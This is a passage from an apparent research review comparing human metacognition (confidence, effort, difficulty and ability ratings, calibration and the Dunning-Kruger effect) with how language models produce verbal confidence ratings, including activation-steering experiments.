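Nisbett and Wilson (1977) had earlier proposed a more radical version of the idea that people infer what is happening in their own minds. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, they argued that people have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes, such as those behind judgments and choices. They argued that people explain their actions by naming a plausible cause, and are right only when it happens to be the real one.

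In an experiment by Valins and Ray, people who were afraid of snakes looked at slides while listening to what they believed was their own heartbeat. The sound sped up when a slide warned of an electric shock, but never when a slide showed a snake. Afterwards, these participants went closer to a live boa constrictor than people who had heard the same sounds and knew they weren't heartbeats. Apparently the first group had concluded that snakes didn't frighten them much. Yet when the researchers asked them directly how afraid of snakes they were, their answers showed no sign of this.

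In another experiment, Bem and McConnell got students to write essays against their own opinions. The students' opinions shifted towards what they had written, but they reported that they had held the new opinions all along.

Critics objected that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the mental processes that people supposedly can't report. A reanalysis of one of the experiments behind the claim found clear evidence that people have some access to these processes. The dispute is now largely about when people have access rather than whether they do.

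Someone can correctly judge that their answer is probably right without knowing that they based this judgment on how quickly the answer came to mind. An accurate confidence rating therefore isn't evidence that the rater understands their own thinking, and someone who is wrong about why they feel confident may still be well calibrated.

### Cues that help and cues that mislead

People use how quickly an answer comes to mind when judging how sure they are, and this is usually a good cue because faster answers are more likely to be correct (Koriat, 2008, *Easy comes, easy goes?*). But anything else that speeds up an answer can also raise confidence. In *Remembering Mistaken for Knowing* (Kelley and Lindsay, 1993), people read a list of words before a general-knowledge quiz. They gave answers that had been on the list faster and with more confidence, even when those answers were plausible but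 wrong.

The look of an item can mislead people in a similar way. Tatz (2023), in *The Role of Extrinsic Cues in Metamemory Illusions*, describes experiments in which researchers changed the size of printed words or blurred them. People expected to remember large or sharp words better, but they remembered them no better than small or blurred ones.

False beliefs about learning also cause errors. Bjork, Dunlosky and Kornell (2012) conclude that people often have a faulty mental model of how they learn and remember. According to *Guiding learners to predict the benefits of retrieval*, learners fail to appreciate the benefits of testing themselves, spacing out their study or forming mental images. They notice such effects more when the conditions vary within a single list, probably because they can then compare the conditions. In a study that compares people with models, a person who gets only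 multiple-choice questions may therefore not allow for how much the options help, while someone who gets both multiple-choice and open questions might.

The most effective way to make judgments of learning more accurate is to delay them. Nelson and Dunlosky (1991) asked people to judge some word pairs immediately after studying them and others after studying more pairs. Gamma was 0.38 for the immediate judgments and 0.90 for the delayed ones. In a meta-analysis of later experiments, Rhodes and Tauber (2011) found a large average advantage for delayed judgments, 0.93 standard deviations.

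The usual explanation for why delayed predictions are more accurate is that right after study the second word is still in mind, so every pair seems easy. Later, the person has to try to recall the word, and success or failure is excellent evidence of how they will do on the test. Spellman and Bjork (1992) proposed instead that successfully recalling a word is itself good practice, which makes the word more likely to come back on the test. If so, making the prediction partly causes it to come true, and its accuracy overstates how well people monitor their memory.

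People's confidence is also more accurate when they rate it after answering. Siedlecka, Paulewicz and Wierzchoń (2016), in *But I Was So Sure!*, gave people anagrams and then asked whether a particular word was the solution. Some participants rated their confidence before seeing the proposed word, some after seeing it but before responding, and some after responding. Confidence was related to accuracy in every condition, but less strongly when people rated it before responding. This is a fairer test than Otomo and Kawachi's experiment, in which participants made predictions before seeing the stimulus.

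People also seem to use different information when they judge a past choice than when they predict future ones. Fleming, Massoni and colleagues (2016) kept a visual task at constant difficulty and asked people to rate their confidence in their last choice and to predict their success on coming ones. Ratings of the last choice depended strongly on how fast and accurate it had been, while predictions depended more on how confident the person had been over a longer series of earlier trials. Still, people who were more confident in their past choices tended to be more confident about future ones.

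### Overconfidence and hard questions

The best-known finding about human calibration is that people are overconfident. *Reverse engineering of metacognition* describes overconfidence, particularly on general-knowledge questions, as a central result of research on judgment since the 1970s.

The choice of questions may be part of the reason. Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, argued that people rely on cues that usually work, while quiz writers favour questions on which those cues fail. The Australia question is an example, since a country's best-known city is often its capital. In one of their experiments, people's mean confidence was about 14 percentage points above the proportion they got right on a typical set of general-knowledge questions. The difference was only about 1 point when people judged which of two German cities had more inhabitants,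 with the pairs formed from a random sample of large cities.

People can also be well calibrated on average when predicting events. Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, asked 502 Americans to predict the winners of a week's professional football games and then estimate how many of their predictions would be right. On average, participants got 60.6% right and estimated 58.7%, so they were slightly underconfident. Individual estimates were much less accurate, differing from the person's actual result by an average of 15.7 percentage points.

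That gap probably makes the participants look worse than they were. Each person predicted only 12 to 16 games, so luck had a large effect on individual scores. Over 14 games, someone who knew their true success rate was 60.6% would still misjudge their actual score by about 10 percentage points on average. Researchers need many more answers from each person to measure individual calibration.

The football estimates also covered a whole set of predictions rather than each one. Gigerenzer and colleagues found that people who were overconfident about single answers were much more accurate when estimating how many of the last 50 they had got right. People's estimates of their total score therefore shouldn't be compared with a model's ratings of individual answers.

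People are usually most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff described this hard-easy effect in 1977, but *Reverse engineering of metacognition* cites several later analyses showing that random errors in people's ratings are enough to produce it.

Suppose someone answers two-option questions and rates their confidence from 50% to 100%. They guess on hard questions, so the correct rating is 50%, and they know the answers to easy questions, so the correct rating is 100%. If half of their ratings are off by 10 points, their mean confidence is 55% on hard questions, because ratings can't go below 50%, and 95% on easy questions, because ratings can't go above 100%. This person looks overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, even though their errors don't come from misjudging difficulty.

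Luck can have the same effect. If a researcher classes questions as hard because few participants got them right, some will be in the hard group only because participants made unlucky guesses. Bad luck lowers the proportion correct without lowering confidence, so the hard group shows extra overconfidence. Koriat avoided this problem by having a separate group judge the difficulty of his word pairs.

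These explanations imply that when a person and a model answer the same questions, the one with fewer correct answers will tend to look more overconfident, even if both rate their confidence in the same way. They don't rule out a real tendency to underestimate how hard a question is.

### The Dunning-Kruger effect

A similar dispute concerns how accurately different people judge their own performance. Kruger and Dunning (1999), in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, gave students tests of humour, grammar and logic and asked how well they had done compared with others. Students in the bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile on average but placed themselves at the 62nd. The best students slightly underestimated their standing. Kruger and Dunning argued that the skills needed to answer well are often the ones needed to recognise a good answer, so people who lack them can't see their own mistakes.

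*Unskilled, Unaware, or Both?* (Krueger and Mueller, 2002) offered a simpler explanation that combines two effects. Most people think they are better than average, and estimates that are only weakly related to true scores always lie closer to the middle than the scores do (regression to the mean). Suppose nobody knows how they compare with others and everyone guesses the 62nd percentile. The bottom quarter will overestimate themselves by about 50 percentile points on average, and the top quarter will underestimate themselves by about 26. This looks much like the original result, even though the weakest students know as much about their standing as the strongest. When Krueger and Mueller statistically removed either effect from their data, poor performers no longer made larger errors than good ones.

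Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021), in *A Rational Model of the Dunning–Kruger Effect Supports Insensitivity to Evidence in Low Performers*, tested explanations of the effect with a mathematical model of how people estimate their scores. In the model, a person starts with a belief about their own ability and adjusts it using an imperfect sense of whether each answer was right. They showed that the effect can arise even if this sense is equally good in everyone, which supports the critics. Then they repeated the grammar and logic tests with about 4,000 people each and compared two versions of the model. The version in which low scorers are worse at telling whether an answer is right fit the data better.

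The usual graph of the Dunning-Kruger effect is poor evidence for Kruger and Dunning's explanation, but the explanation may be partly correct, at least for grammar and logic. If the rater that does worse on a task is also worse at judging its own performance, correcting for task performance could remove a real difference in self-judgment along with the false one.

### How well people separate right answers from errors

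Most people can tell their right answers from their errors better than chance, but less well than their task performance would predict. The clearest figures come from perception tasks. Shekhar and Rahnev (2023), in *How Do Humans Give Confidence?*, analysed three large data sets from the Confidence Database, a public collection of experiments with confidence ratings. In two of them, only 12 of 79 people had an M-ratio above 1, meaning that their confidence separated right answers from errors better than their performance would predict.

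How accurate people's confidence is depends on the task. In their review of earlier work, Cash and colleagues report that confidence distinguishes right responses from wrong ones less well on mental tasks than on physical ones. There is no single human score to compare a model with, so people have to do the same task as the model.

A group that does worse on a task can also seem worse at judging its own answers, even when it isn't. Several studies had concluded that people with schizophrenia are worse at judging their own answers. A 2020 meta-analysis by Rouy and colleagues, described in *Reverse engineering of metacognition*, found this deficit only in studies that hadn't controlled for how well participants did on the task.

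Researchers also disagree about whether someone who judges their own memory well will judge their own eyesight or reasoning well. Cash and colleagues cite evidence that people's sensitivity is similar across tasks with similar structures. In *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?*, Mazancieux, Fleming and colleagues (2020) tested 181 people on four tasks covering two kinds of memory, visual perception and executive function (the control of one's own thinking). People with higher metacognitive efficiency on one task tended to have higher efficiency on the others, which suggests the ability is partly general.

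Low correlations between tasks would be weak evidence against a general metacognitive ability, because M-ratio, a measure of metacognitive efficiency, is so unreliable. Even if two tasks measured exactly the same ability, their M-ratios would correlate only about as strongly as Rahnev found for a single task on different days.

A person's overall level of confidence is much more stable. In 1892, the psychologists Fullerton and Cattell noted that some observers are nearly always confident and others seldom are. A high average rating may therefore reflect how a person uses the scale, regardless of how much they know about the subject.

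### Models of how confidence arises

Process models try to specify, in equations, how a person turns cues (the information behind a rating) into a number. Most of them are about perception and build on signal detection theory. In the simplest version, confidence is the distance between the evidence and the cut-off, and M-ratio is always 1.

Many models explain why M-ratio is usually below 1 by adding noise between the evidence and the rating. In this "noisy readout", the person rates the same evidence that produced the answer but reads it imperfectly. *Reverse engineering of metacognition* distinguishes noisy readout from noisy reporting, as when someone feels 75% sure but says 80%.

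In other models, a person can gather more evidence after answering. Someone asked for the capital of Australia might say "Sydney" and then remember that the Australian parliament is in Canberra. This can explain why people change their minds and how an M-ratio can be higher than 1.

In a second-order model, confidence is based on a separate signal that is related to the evidence behind the answer but not identical to it. The person uses this signal and the answer they have just given to estimate the probability that the answer is right. This is a bit like using one's own view of the evidence to judge someone else's answer.

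Shekhar and Rahnev fitted 14 models to the same three data sets and compared the models using a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra adjustable parameters. In one data set, 59 people decided whether a grid contained more X's or O's, with about 3,350 trials each. In another, 20 people judged which way a striped patch was tilted, at three levels of contrast. In the third, 45 people judged the direction of moving dots, at eight levels of difficulty.

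| Idea | How models based on it did |
|---|---|
| Noisy readout, with more noise at higher levels of confidence | Best for letters and stripes, third for moving dots |
| More evidence after the decision | No clear support for letters and stripes, but improved the fit for most people with moving dots |
| A separate signal for confidence | Not consistently preferred in any form |
| Only evidence for the chosen answer counts | Among the worst for letters and stripes, best for moving dots |
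| Noisy readout plus an estimate of how clear the stimulus is | Near the top for stripes and moving dots, not testable for letters |

The result for moving dots seems to differ because people became more confident as the task got easier, even when they were wrong. With the striped patches, they became less confident in their errors as the task got easier, as signal detection theory predicts. Shekhar and Rahnev suggest that people could see how orderly the dots' motion was and used this, an intrinsic cue in Koriat's terms, as a sign that the trial was easy.

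They then built a model that combined the two most consistent ideas, noise that grows with confidence and the influence of visible clarity. By their main score, it fit the moving-dot data better than any other model and was statistically tied with the best model on the striped-patch data.

Shekhar and Rahnev's model comparison calls for caution because they had proposed the winning noise model in earlier work, and they built the combined model after seeing how the other models performed on the same data. The evidence against second-order models is also limited, because the experiments couldn't reliably determine how closely the two signals were related. In these experiments, people had unlimited time to respond, and the stimuli had already disappeared. Evidence gathered after the decision probably matters more when people answer in a hurry or when the question stays visible.

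The models in which people calculate the probability that they are right did badly in both experiments that used several levels of difficulty. This suggests that a confidence rating of 80% may not come from anything like an estimate of probability, even if it is well calibrated.

It is also unclear how far these results apply to questions about general knowledge. Twenty-six researchers agreed in *Consensus Goals in the Field of Visual Metacognition* (Rahnev, Balsdon and colleagues, 2022) that the modelling of confidence is still at an early stage, even in vision. One of their goals for the next five years was to move beyond tasks with two possible answers. Recalling the capital of Australia differs from these experiments much more than a visual task with several possible answers would, since a person may have many candidate answers and years of associations with each.

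### Ratings by oneself and by others

If people base their confidence largely on intrinsic cues, an observer who sees the same question should predict their success almost as well as they do. A rating reflects private knowledge only to the extent that it predicts the rater's own results better than other people's ratings do. Koriat cites several studies in which one participant's judgments of learning moderately predicted another participant's recall, presumably because the same items are hard for most people.

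In *A Comparison of Three Predictors of an Individual's Memory Performance*, Nelson, Leonesio and colleagues (1986) asked people general-knowledge questions. When someone couldn't recall an answer, they asked how likely that person was to recognise it later. People's own ratings predicted their later performance better than other people's average ratings did, so they contained some private information. But the proportion of other people who knew the answer was a better predictor than either.

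A single person's rating is at a disadvantage in this comparison because it is noisy, while a proportion based on many people measures difficulty very precisely. A rating can also add useful information without being the best predictor on its own, so a better test is whether it still helps to predict the person's success once the question's difficulty is known.

Koriat's experiment gives a rough idea of how the balance can shift toward private information. In the first round, the students' predictions agreed with the other group's estimates of difficulty almost as closely (a gamma of 0.54) as with their own later recall (0.58). After they had studied and taken a test on the same list, their predictions agreed less with the other group's estimates (0.46) and more with their own recall (0.67). These figures can't give the exact share of private information because they don't show how well the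 other group's estimates would have predicted each student's recall.

An observer who watches someone answer has more information about whether the answer is right than one who sees only the question. Brennan and Williams (1995, *The Feeling of Another's Knowing*) played listeners recordings of people answering general-knowledge questions. The listeners thought an answer less likely to be right when the speaker had hesitated or used a rising intonation. Hesitation is the outward sign of one of the main mnemonic cues, so a rater with access to that cue may still know little that an attentive listener couldn't detect.

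## What people's ratings of effort, difficulty and ability add

Researchers who study emotion and those who study teaching both collect appraisal ratings, such as effort, but neither group started doing so to identify wrong answers.

### Where the ratings come from

Appraisal theory holds that people's emotions depend on how they evaluate a situation. A student who fails an exam may feel angry if they blame the examiner and guilty if they blame themselves. In 1985, the psychologists Craig Smith and Phoebe Ellsworth asked students to recall times when they had felt each of 15 emotions and to rate those situations. Six dimensions distinguished the emotions: pleasantness, expected effort, certainty, attention, whether oneself or someone else was responsible, and how much circumstances controlled what happened. In Klaus Scherer's version of the theory, people assess whether an event is new, pleasant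 and relevant to their goals, whether they can cope with it, and whether it fits their standards.

These dimensions were meant to explain why someone feels fear rather than anger, so the theory gives no particular reason to expect them to predict whether an answer is correct. Even certainty, which sounds like confidence, mostly concerns whether people understand what is happening to them and can tell what will happen next.

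Effort ratings also have a separate history in education. Cognitive load theory is about how to design lessons that don't overload working memory, which can hold only a small amount of information at once. In 1992, the educational psychologist Fred Paas proposed measuring cognitive load with a single question, in which people rate how much mental effort they put in, from "very, very low" to "very, very high" on a nine-point scale. Most studies of cognitive load use this question or a variant of it, according to *Looking at Mental Effort Appraisals through a Metacognitive Lens* (Scheiter, Ackerman and Hoogerheide, 2020).

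Researchers in this field use effort ratings mainly to compare teaching methods. For instance, students who learn from worked examples report less effort and do better than students who solve the same problems without help. Scheiter and colleagues found few studies that checked whether students reported their effort accurately.

### Required effort and chosen effort

In 2006, Koriat, Ma'ayan and Nussinson distinguished data-driven effort, which is the amount a task requires, from goal-driven effort, which is the amount a person decides to put in. Suppose a student revising capitals spends two minutes on Burkina Faso because "Ouagadougou" is hard to remember, and two minutes on Australia because the teacher has said it will be in the exam. The time spent on Burkina Faso is a sign that the item is hard, so the student should be less confident of remembering it. The student chose to spend the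 time on Australia and expects it to help, so they should be more confident of remembering that capital.

Koriat and colleagues made the same distinction by changing the question, in a 2014 experiment described in detail in *Dissociations between data-driven and goal-driven effort reports* (Van Kessel, Ashburner and Risko, 2023). People studied 60 word pairs for as long as they liked, then rated their effort and their chance of recalling each pair. One group rated how much study each pair had required, and the other rated how much study they had chosen to invest. Higher effort ratings went with lower predictions and worse recall in the first group, but with slightly higher predictions and slightly better recall in the second. The groups had also practised with different instructions, so the wording of the scale may not explain the whole difference.

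In a second experiment, people watched someone else study an item for a short or a long time. Those asked how much effort the item required expected the person to remember it better after a short time, while those asked how much effort the person chose to put in expected better memory after a long time. The observers had no effort of their own to report, so the difference must have come from how they interpreted the study time.

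Van Kessel and colleagues had 182 people watch an 11-minute statistics lecture and rate both the effort it required and the effort they chose to invest. The participants then predicted their score on a 12-question test, took the test and estimated their score. The table shows how each effort rating correlated with the other measures after adjusting for the other effort rating.

| | Required effort | Chosen effort |
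|---|---|---|
| Test score | −0.36 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Predicted score | −0.49 | 0.32 |
| Estimated score after the test | −0.38 | 0.16 |
| Liking for the lecture | −0.27 | 0.43 |

People who had chosen to work harder expected to do better, but there was no clear sign that they did. Ratings of the effort the task demanded and the effort people chose to give were positively correlated (0.35). Koriat's account seems to imply that people divide a fixed amount of effort between the two, which should have made the correlation negative. Because it was positive, each rating partly hid the other's effect. Without adjusting for demanded effort, chosen effort had almost no relationship with predicted scores (0.13).

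Many studies mix the two kinds of effort, or mix effort with difficulty. *The more total cognitive load is reduced by cues, the better retention*, a meta-analysis of multimedia lessons, counts answers to two different questions as measures of cognitive load. One study asked how much effort students had put into learning the information, and another asked how easy or difficult the instructions were to understand. Many other studies don't report their exact wording, and translation adds another problem because the words for effort suggest different kinds of effort in different languages. Endres, Bender and colleagues (2025), in *Developing the Mental Effort and Load–Translingual Scale (MEL-TS)*, therefore developed separate questions for invested effort and perceived load that are meant to work across languages.

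People may also interpret the same question differently. Scheiter and colleagues describe a 2011 study by Miele and colleagues in which people who thought intelligence was fixed took hard study as a sign that they had reached their limits, and expected to remember less. People who thought they could improve their intelligence took hard study as a sign of engagement and expected to remember more.

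### How well each rating predicts right answers

The most direct comparison of people's effort, difficulty and confidence ratings is a 2023 study by Hoch and colleagues, who ran three online experiments with a total of 746 people. Each person gave only one kind of rating, on a scale up to 100, right after each answer. They rated how much effort they had invested, how much effort the problem had required, how difficult it was, or how confident they were that their solution was correct.

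In the first experiment, 284 people worked on 17 word problems designed to suggest a wrong answer. One asked how long a row of 25 soldiers is if they stand 3 metres apart. The answer is 72 metres, because 25 soldiers have 24 gaps between them, but most people first think of 75. In the second experiment, 224 people saw 30 silhouettes and had to work out which of seven geometric pieces wasn't needed to make each one. In the third, 238 people saw 36 three-dimensional figures and had to pick the rotated copy of each from five options. People got 56% right on the word problems, 43% on the silhouettes and 73% on the rotations, and averaged 22 to 26 seconds per item.

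Hoch and colleagues calculated how closely each person's ratings were related to the time spent on each item (an ordinary correlation) and to whether the answer was right (gamma). The table shows the averages across people.

| Rating | Time spent, all tasks | Right answer, word problems | Right answer, silhouettes | Right answer, rotations | Right answer, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort invested | 0.49 | −0.06 | −0.16 | −0.34 | −0.18 |
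| Effort required | 0.46 | −0.16 | −0.24 | −0.38 | −0.25 |
| Difficulty | 0.41 | −0.17 | −0.38 | −0.44 | −0.32 |
| Confidence | −0.21 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.41 |

Across the three tasks, confidence correlated more strongly with correctness, regardless of sign, than either kind of effort did. Its lead over difficulty was not statistically significant. The gamma of 0.41 for confidence means that, excluding ties, a person's right answer had a higher confidence rating than one of their errors about 70% of the time. For invested effort, the right answer had the lower rating about 59% of the time.

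All four ratings had their highest gammas on the rotations, but this may be because gamma rises with accuracy and that task was the easiest. Comparing the ratings within a task is fairer, because the four groups got similar proportions right.

Hoch and colleagues suggest that invested effort predicts errors poorly because people sometimes work hard in vain. Another possible reason is that effort can also prevent errors. In the word problems, someone who stops to count the gaps and gets the right answer has spent more effort than someone who wrongly writes down 75 metres at once. High effort on such problems can be a sign of a hard question, which makes errors more likely, or of a careful answer, which makes them less likely, and these effects would partly cancel out.

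The effort question that Bhattacharyya and colleagues gave to models is closest to the one about invested effort, which is the weakest predictor in people. If models' effort ratings predict errors well, the difference between models and people is therefore larger for this wording than for the other.

The study by Hoch and colleagues can't show whether effort ratings add anything to confidence ratings, because nobody gave both. A weaker predictor can still be useful if it predicts errors that the stronger one misses. The researchers also chose tasks on which extra effort should help, so the results may not apply to trivia questions, where thinking longer often doesn't produce the answer.

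### Bias in effort ratings

Feedback can change people's effort ratings without changing their effort. In three experiments by Raaijmakers and colleagues, described by Scheiter and colleagues, students solved problems and then got fake feedback before rating their effort. Those told they had done badly reported more effort than those told they had done well, and the ratings of students who got no feedback fell in between. The students had already finished the problems, so the feedback could only have changed how they judged their effort.

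Effort ratings also depend on when people are asked. When van Gog and colleagues asked students for one effort rating at the end of a series of problems, it was higher than the average of the ratings they gave after each problem. In a follow-up experiment, this happened with complex problems but not with simple ones. People may remember the hardest moments best, so a single overall rating isn't a substitute for ratings of each item.

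People's effort ratings generally rise when a task gets more complex. Scheiter and colleagues found that researchers had not calculated how closely an individual's ratings follow their actual effort, although they do calculate how closely an individual's confidence follows correctness. This is difficult because there is no agreed measure of actual effort. Candidates include time spent, pupil size, heart rate, brain activity and skin conductance, but the bodily measures also respond to emotion and differ between people for reasons unrelated to effort.

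When ratings and bodily measures disagree, researchers can't easily tell which is wrong. Antonenko and Niederhauser gave students web-style texts with or without previews of the linked pages. Brain recordings suggested that the previews reduced effort, but the students' ratings showed no difference, and the researchers questioned the ratings. Paas and colleagues had earlier found that effort ratings differed between task designs, but heart rate differed only between work and rest, and they questioned the heart-rate measure.

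Hoch and colleagues concluded from the strong link between time and effort ratings that these ratings, like confidence, are open to bias. This is plausible, but the link is weak evidence for it. The time people spend on a task can mislead them about whether they are right, but it is also one of the most obvious measures of how hard they worked. A correlation of 0.49 between time and reported effort could mean that people rely too much on time or that they report their effort fairly well.

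### Effort and learning across many studies

*The Relation Between Perceived Mental Effort, Monitoring Judgments, and Learning Outcomes* (David, Biwer and colleagues, 2024), a meta-analysis, comes closer to showing whether effort ratings add anything to confidence ratings. It combined studies of how learners' effort ratings relate to their actual results and to their judgments of how well they have learned, which include confidence ratings. Higher effort went with lower judgments (a standardised coefficient of −0.19), and higher judgments went with better results (0.29). The indirect link from effort to results through these judgments was only −0.05, about the product of the other two coefficients. An earlier meta-analysis by Baars and colleagues found a stronger correlation between effort and judgments (−0.35).

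*Cognitive Load and Challenges in Self-regulation*, which introduces a collection of papers that includes the meta-analysis, describes the link between effort and results as fully mediated by the learners' judgments, meaning that effort ratings were related to results only through how well people thought they had learned. If this holds in general, a researcher who already has confidence ratings gains little by also asking about effort.

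The lecture study suggests the opposite. A calculation from the correlations that Van Kessel and colleagues published gives a correlation of about −0.2 between required effort and test scores after adjusting for people's predictions of their scores, and a similar one after adjusting for their estimates after the test. Required effort therefore added some information about who would do badly, though this comes from a single lecture and concerns differences between people rather than between questions.

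The wording of the effort question may explain part of the disagreement. If a meta-analysis combines ratings of required and chosen effort, their opposite links with performance will partly cancel out. David and colleagues found no significant difference between wordings, but they had few studies of each kind to compare.

### Self-rated ability

*Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?* (Zell and Krizan, 2014) combined 22 meta-analyses of how people's ratings of their own ability relate to their measured performance. The average correlation was 0.29, so self-ratings account for about 8% of the variance in performance. A separate meta-analysis, *The capability to align estimated performance with actual performance*, found a similar correlation of 0.32.

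The correlation varied with the subject and with how researchers asked about it:

| Comparison | Average correlations |
|---|---|
| Weakest and strongest subject | Nonverbal skills 0.09, language competence 0.63 |
| Breadth of the rating | General ability 0.18, specific ability 0.28 |
| Timing of the rating | Before the task 0.27, after it 0.29 |
| Complexity of the task | High 0.20, low 0.32 |
| Scoring of the task | By someone's judgment 0.22, by an objective test 0.30 |

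Zell and Krizan suggest that people judge their language skills well because they get constant feedback on them, while few people learn whether they read someone's body language correctly. Each comparison in the table rests on a few meta-analyses, and Zell and Krizan did not test whether the differences were statistically significant. Errors in measuring ability and performance also weaken the observed relationship. In the ten meta-analyses that reported figures with and without a correction for these errors, the correction raised the average correlation from 0.27 to 0.35.

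Zell and Krizan's 0.29 and the gamma of 0.41 for confidence measure different things, so the lower figure doesn't show that people judge their ability less well than their answers. The 0.29 measures whether people who rate themselves highly do better than people who don't. The gamma measures whether a person's ratings are higher on the questions that person gets right. Someone could know that they are better at geography than most people without knowing which of their answers are wrong, or spot every error they make without knowing how they compare with others.

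Bhattacharyya and colleagues asked models about their ability to solve the specific task, a much narrower question than most in the synthesis. The better results for specific ratings suggest that narrow questions would also work better in people, but a proper comparison with models would require people to rate their ability on individual items. These ratings may be hard to distinguish from confidence, because feeling able to answer a question is nearly the same as expecting to get it right.

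### Pleasantness and interest

*The Unpleasantness of Thinking* (David, Vassena and Bijleveld, 2024) combined earlier studies and found that mental effort was strongly associated with negative feelings across many kinds of people and tasks. The analysis covered 358 tasks and 4,670 people, according to Simply Psychology's *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Association Between Mental Effort and Negative Affect*. An unpleasantness rating may therefore contain some of the same information as an effort rating. But the lecture study suggests that this depends on the kind of effort, since people who chose to work harder tended to like the lecture more.

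People's feelings seem to be much more closely related to their predicted scores than to their actual scores. In the lecture study, liking correlated at 0.47 with predicted scores but only 0.13 with actual scores, and the latter correlation was not statistically significant. Positive feelings such as excitement correlated at 0.30 with predicted scores and 0.01 with actual scores. Negative feelings such as distress predicted actual scores somewhat better, correlating at −0.21, although few people reported any.

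Ratings of this kind may be more useful for predicting what people will do next. *Cognitive Control*, a review of how people direct their own thinking, reports that ratings of satisfaction, confidence and effort explained people's decisions to repeat a task better than the corresponding objective measures did.

There is little evidence on how feelings relate to errors. The lecture study compared people after a single lecture, so it can't show whether someone is more likely to get a question wrong when they find that question unpleasant. It also didn't cover two of the feelings models have been asked to rate (effect on self-esteem and relevance to one's goals). So even if these ratings barely predict models' errors, we can't yet conclude that models differ from people in this respect.

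### Which ratings have a criterion

A criterion is an independent standard that shows whether a rating is correct, as the answer key does for confidence. Researchers often test effort ratings against the answer key too, but it doesn't show whether those ratings are accurate. Someone who works hard on the soldier problem, reports high effort and answers 72 metres has rated their effort accurately, even though the rating predicts the wrong outcome. So the weak link between effort and errors in Hoch and colleagues' study isn't evidence that people judge their own effort poorly.

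Even with a good measure of actual effort, researchers couldn't say that someone overestimates their effort by 10 points, because an effort rating of 7 has no fixed equivalent in seconds or pupil size. Scheiter and colleagues conclude that researchers can still test whether effort ratings rise and fall with other measures across many items, ideally using several measures at once. Task complexity is one possible measure, but in the rotation experiment the angle of rotation correlated at only 0.09 with the time people took.

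| Rating | Possible criterion | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to answer this question | Whether the answer is right | Overlaps heavily with confidence |
| Ability compared with other people | Rank on a test | Applies to a whole test, not to single answers |
| Difficulty for people in general | Share of people who get it right | Doesn't test knowledge of oneself |
| Understanding | Follow-up questions on the same material | Depends on which questions the researcher picks |
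| Effort required | Time spent or complexity of the task | No agreed measure and no common units |
| Effort chosen | Time spent or bodily measures | Same, and neither separates chosen from required effort |
| Pleasantness, self-esteem, relevance to goals | None | Later choices can support a rating but can't show that it is correct |

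## How a language model produces a confidence rating

A language model produces a confidence rating the same way it produces any other text, by predicting the next token. Information in the model about its answer can affect that prediction, but so can the wording of the request and the numbers that people usually write in similar contexts.

### From the answer to the number

The model represents each token of the text as a long list of numbers, called the token's state. The states pass through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model updates a token's state with information from earlier tokens but never from later ones. After the last layer, the model uses the newest token's state to compute a probability for each token that could come next.

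Suppose a researcher gives a model a prompt that ends with "What is the capital of Australia? Answer:". From its internal state at the colon, the model computes a probability of perhaps 0.85 for "Canberra" (the token probability) and writes that word. The researcher then asks how sure the model is, from 0 to 100, and ends the question with "Confidence:". From its internal state at this second colon, the model computes probabilities for different numbers, perhaps 0.5 for "95" and 0.3 for "90", and writes "95".

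The 95 and the 0.85 come from predictions at different points in the text, so they need not match. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, notes that a model can't use its token probabilities directly, since they exist only after the last layer, though it may have access to earlier signals that lead to them. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, measured both kinds of confidence in four models and found correlations of only about 0.3 to 0.4 between them.

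Early studies gave mixed results on how far to trust stated confidence or token probabilities. Saurav Kadavath and colleagues (2022) found that large models were fairly well calibrated overall. Katherine Tian and colleagues (2023) found that, for models trained with human feedback, stated confidence could be better calibrated than token probabilities. Miao Xiong and colleagues (2024) found that stated confidence was too high across many models and prompts and was a poor guide to which answers were right. These findings are compatible, since stated confidence can be better calibrated than token probabilities and still be too high.

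Training a text predictor to be a chatbot probably contributes to the overconfidence. *Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which training with human feedback made it worse. Moran and Whiting, in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, suggest why training that rewards a model for each correct solution might do the same. Neither a confident wrong answer nor an admission of doubt is rewarded, so the model can only gain by committing to an answer.

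If training works like this, high confidence should be a general tendency of a model, and some evidence suggests that it is. Moran and Whiting found that models more confident than others on one set of questions tended to be more confident on other sets too, with a typical correlation of about 0.5. But this doesn't show that training created the tendency. Zhao and colleagues propose a more direct test, which would compare the same model before and after each stage of training.

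### When the rating forms

A model might work out its confidence while answering or only when asked for it. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested these possibilities in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, mostly with trivia questions and Gemma 3 27B, a Google model whose internal states outsiders can inspect. The prompt contained a question and the model's own answer, followed by a line break, rating instructions and a final colon. The model then had to choose a confidence category without first reasoning in writing. Its ratings had an AUROC2 of 0.71.

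The line break comes before the instructions, so the model's state there can't depend on a request for a rating. If changing that state changes the rating, the model must have formed something like confidence before it read the request.

Kumaran and colleagues first used activation steering. They calculated the average difference between the model's states on high-confidence and low-confidence questions, then added it to the states on new questions. Adding it at the line break raised the ratings and subtracting it lowered them, most strongly at layers 21 to 25. At the final colon, the effect was strongest at layers 30 to 35. Steering had no effect at the token just after the line break or at the colon just before the answer.

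They also disrupted the model in other ways. For the last three rows of the table, they used a shorter prompt with ratings from 0 to 9.

| Change | Effect on the rating |
|---|---|
| Replace the answer's tokens with an average of other answers | High ratings fall to the lowest category |
| Same, but restore the original state at the line break | Partial recovery, strongest at layer 25 |
| Same, but restore the original state at the final colon | Nearly full recovery after layer 30 |
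| Insert the line-break state from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one | Confidence falls, most at layer 26 |
| Stop the final colon from taking in the question and answer | About 10% of ratings change, the same as in a control condition |
| Stop the final colon from taking in the line break | Up to 21% of ratings change |
| Stop the line break from taking in the answer | About 20% of ratings change |

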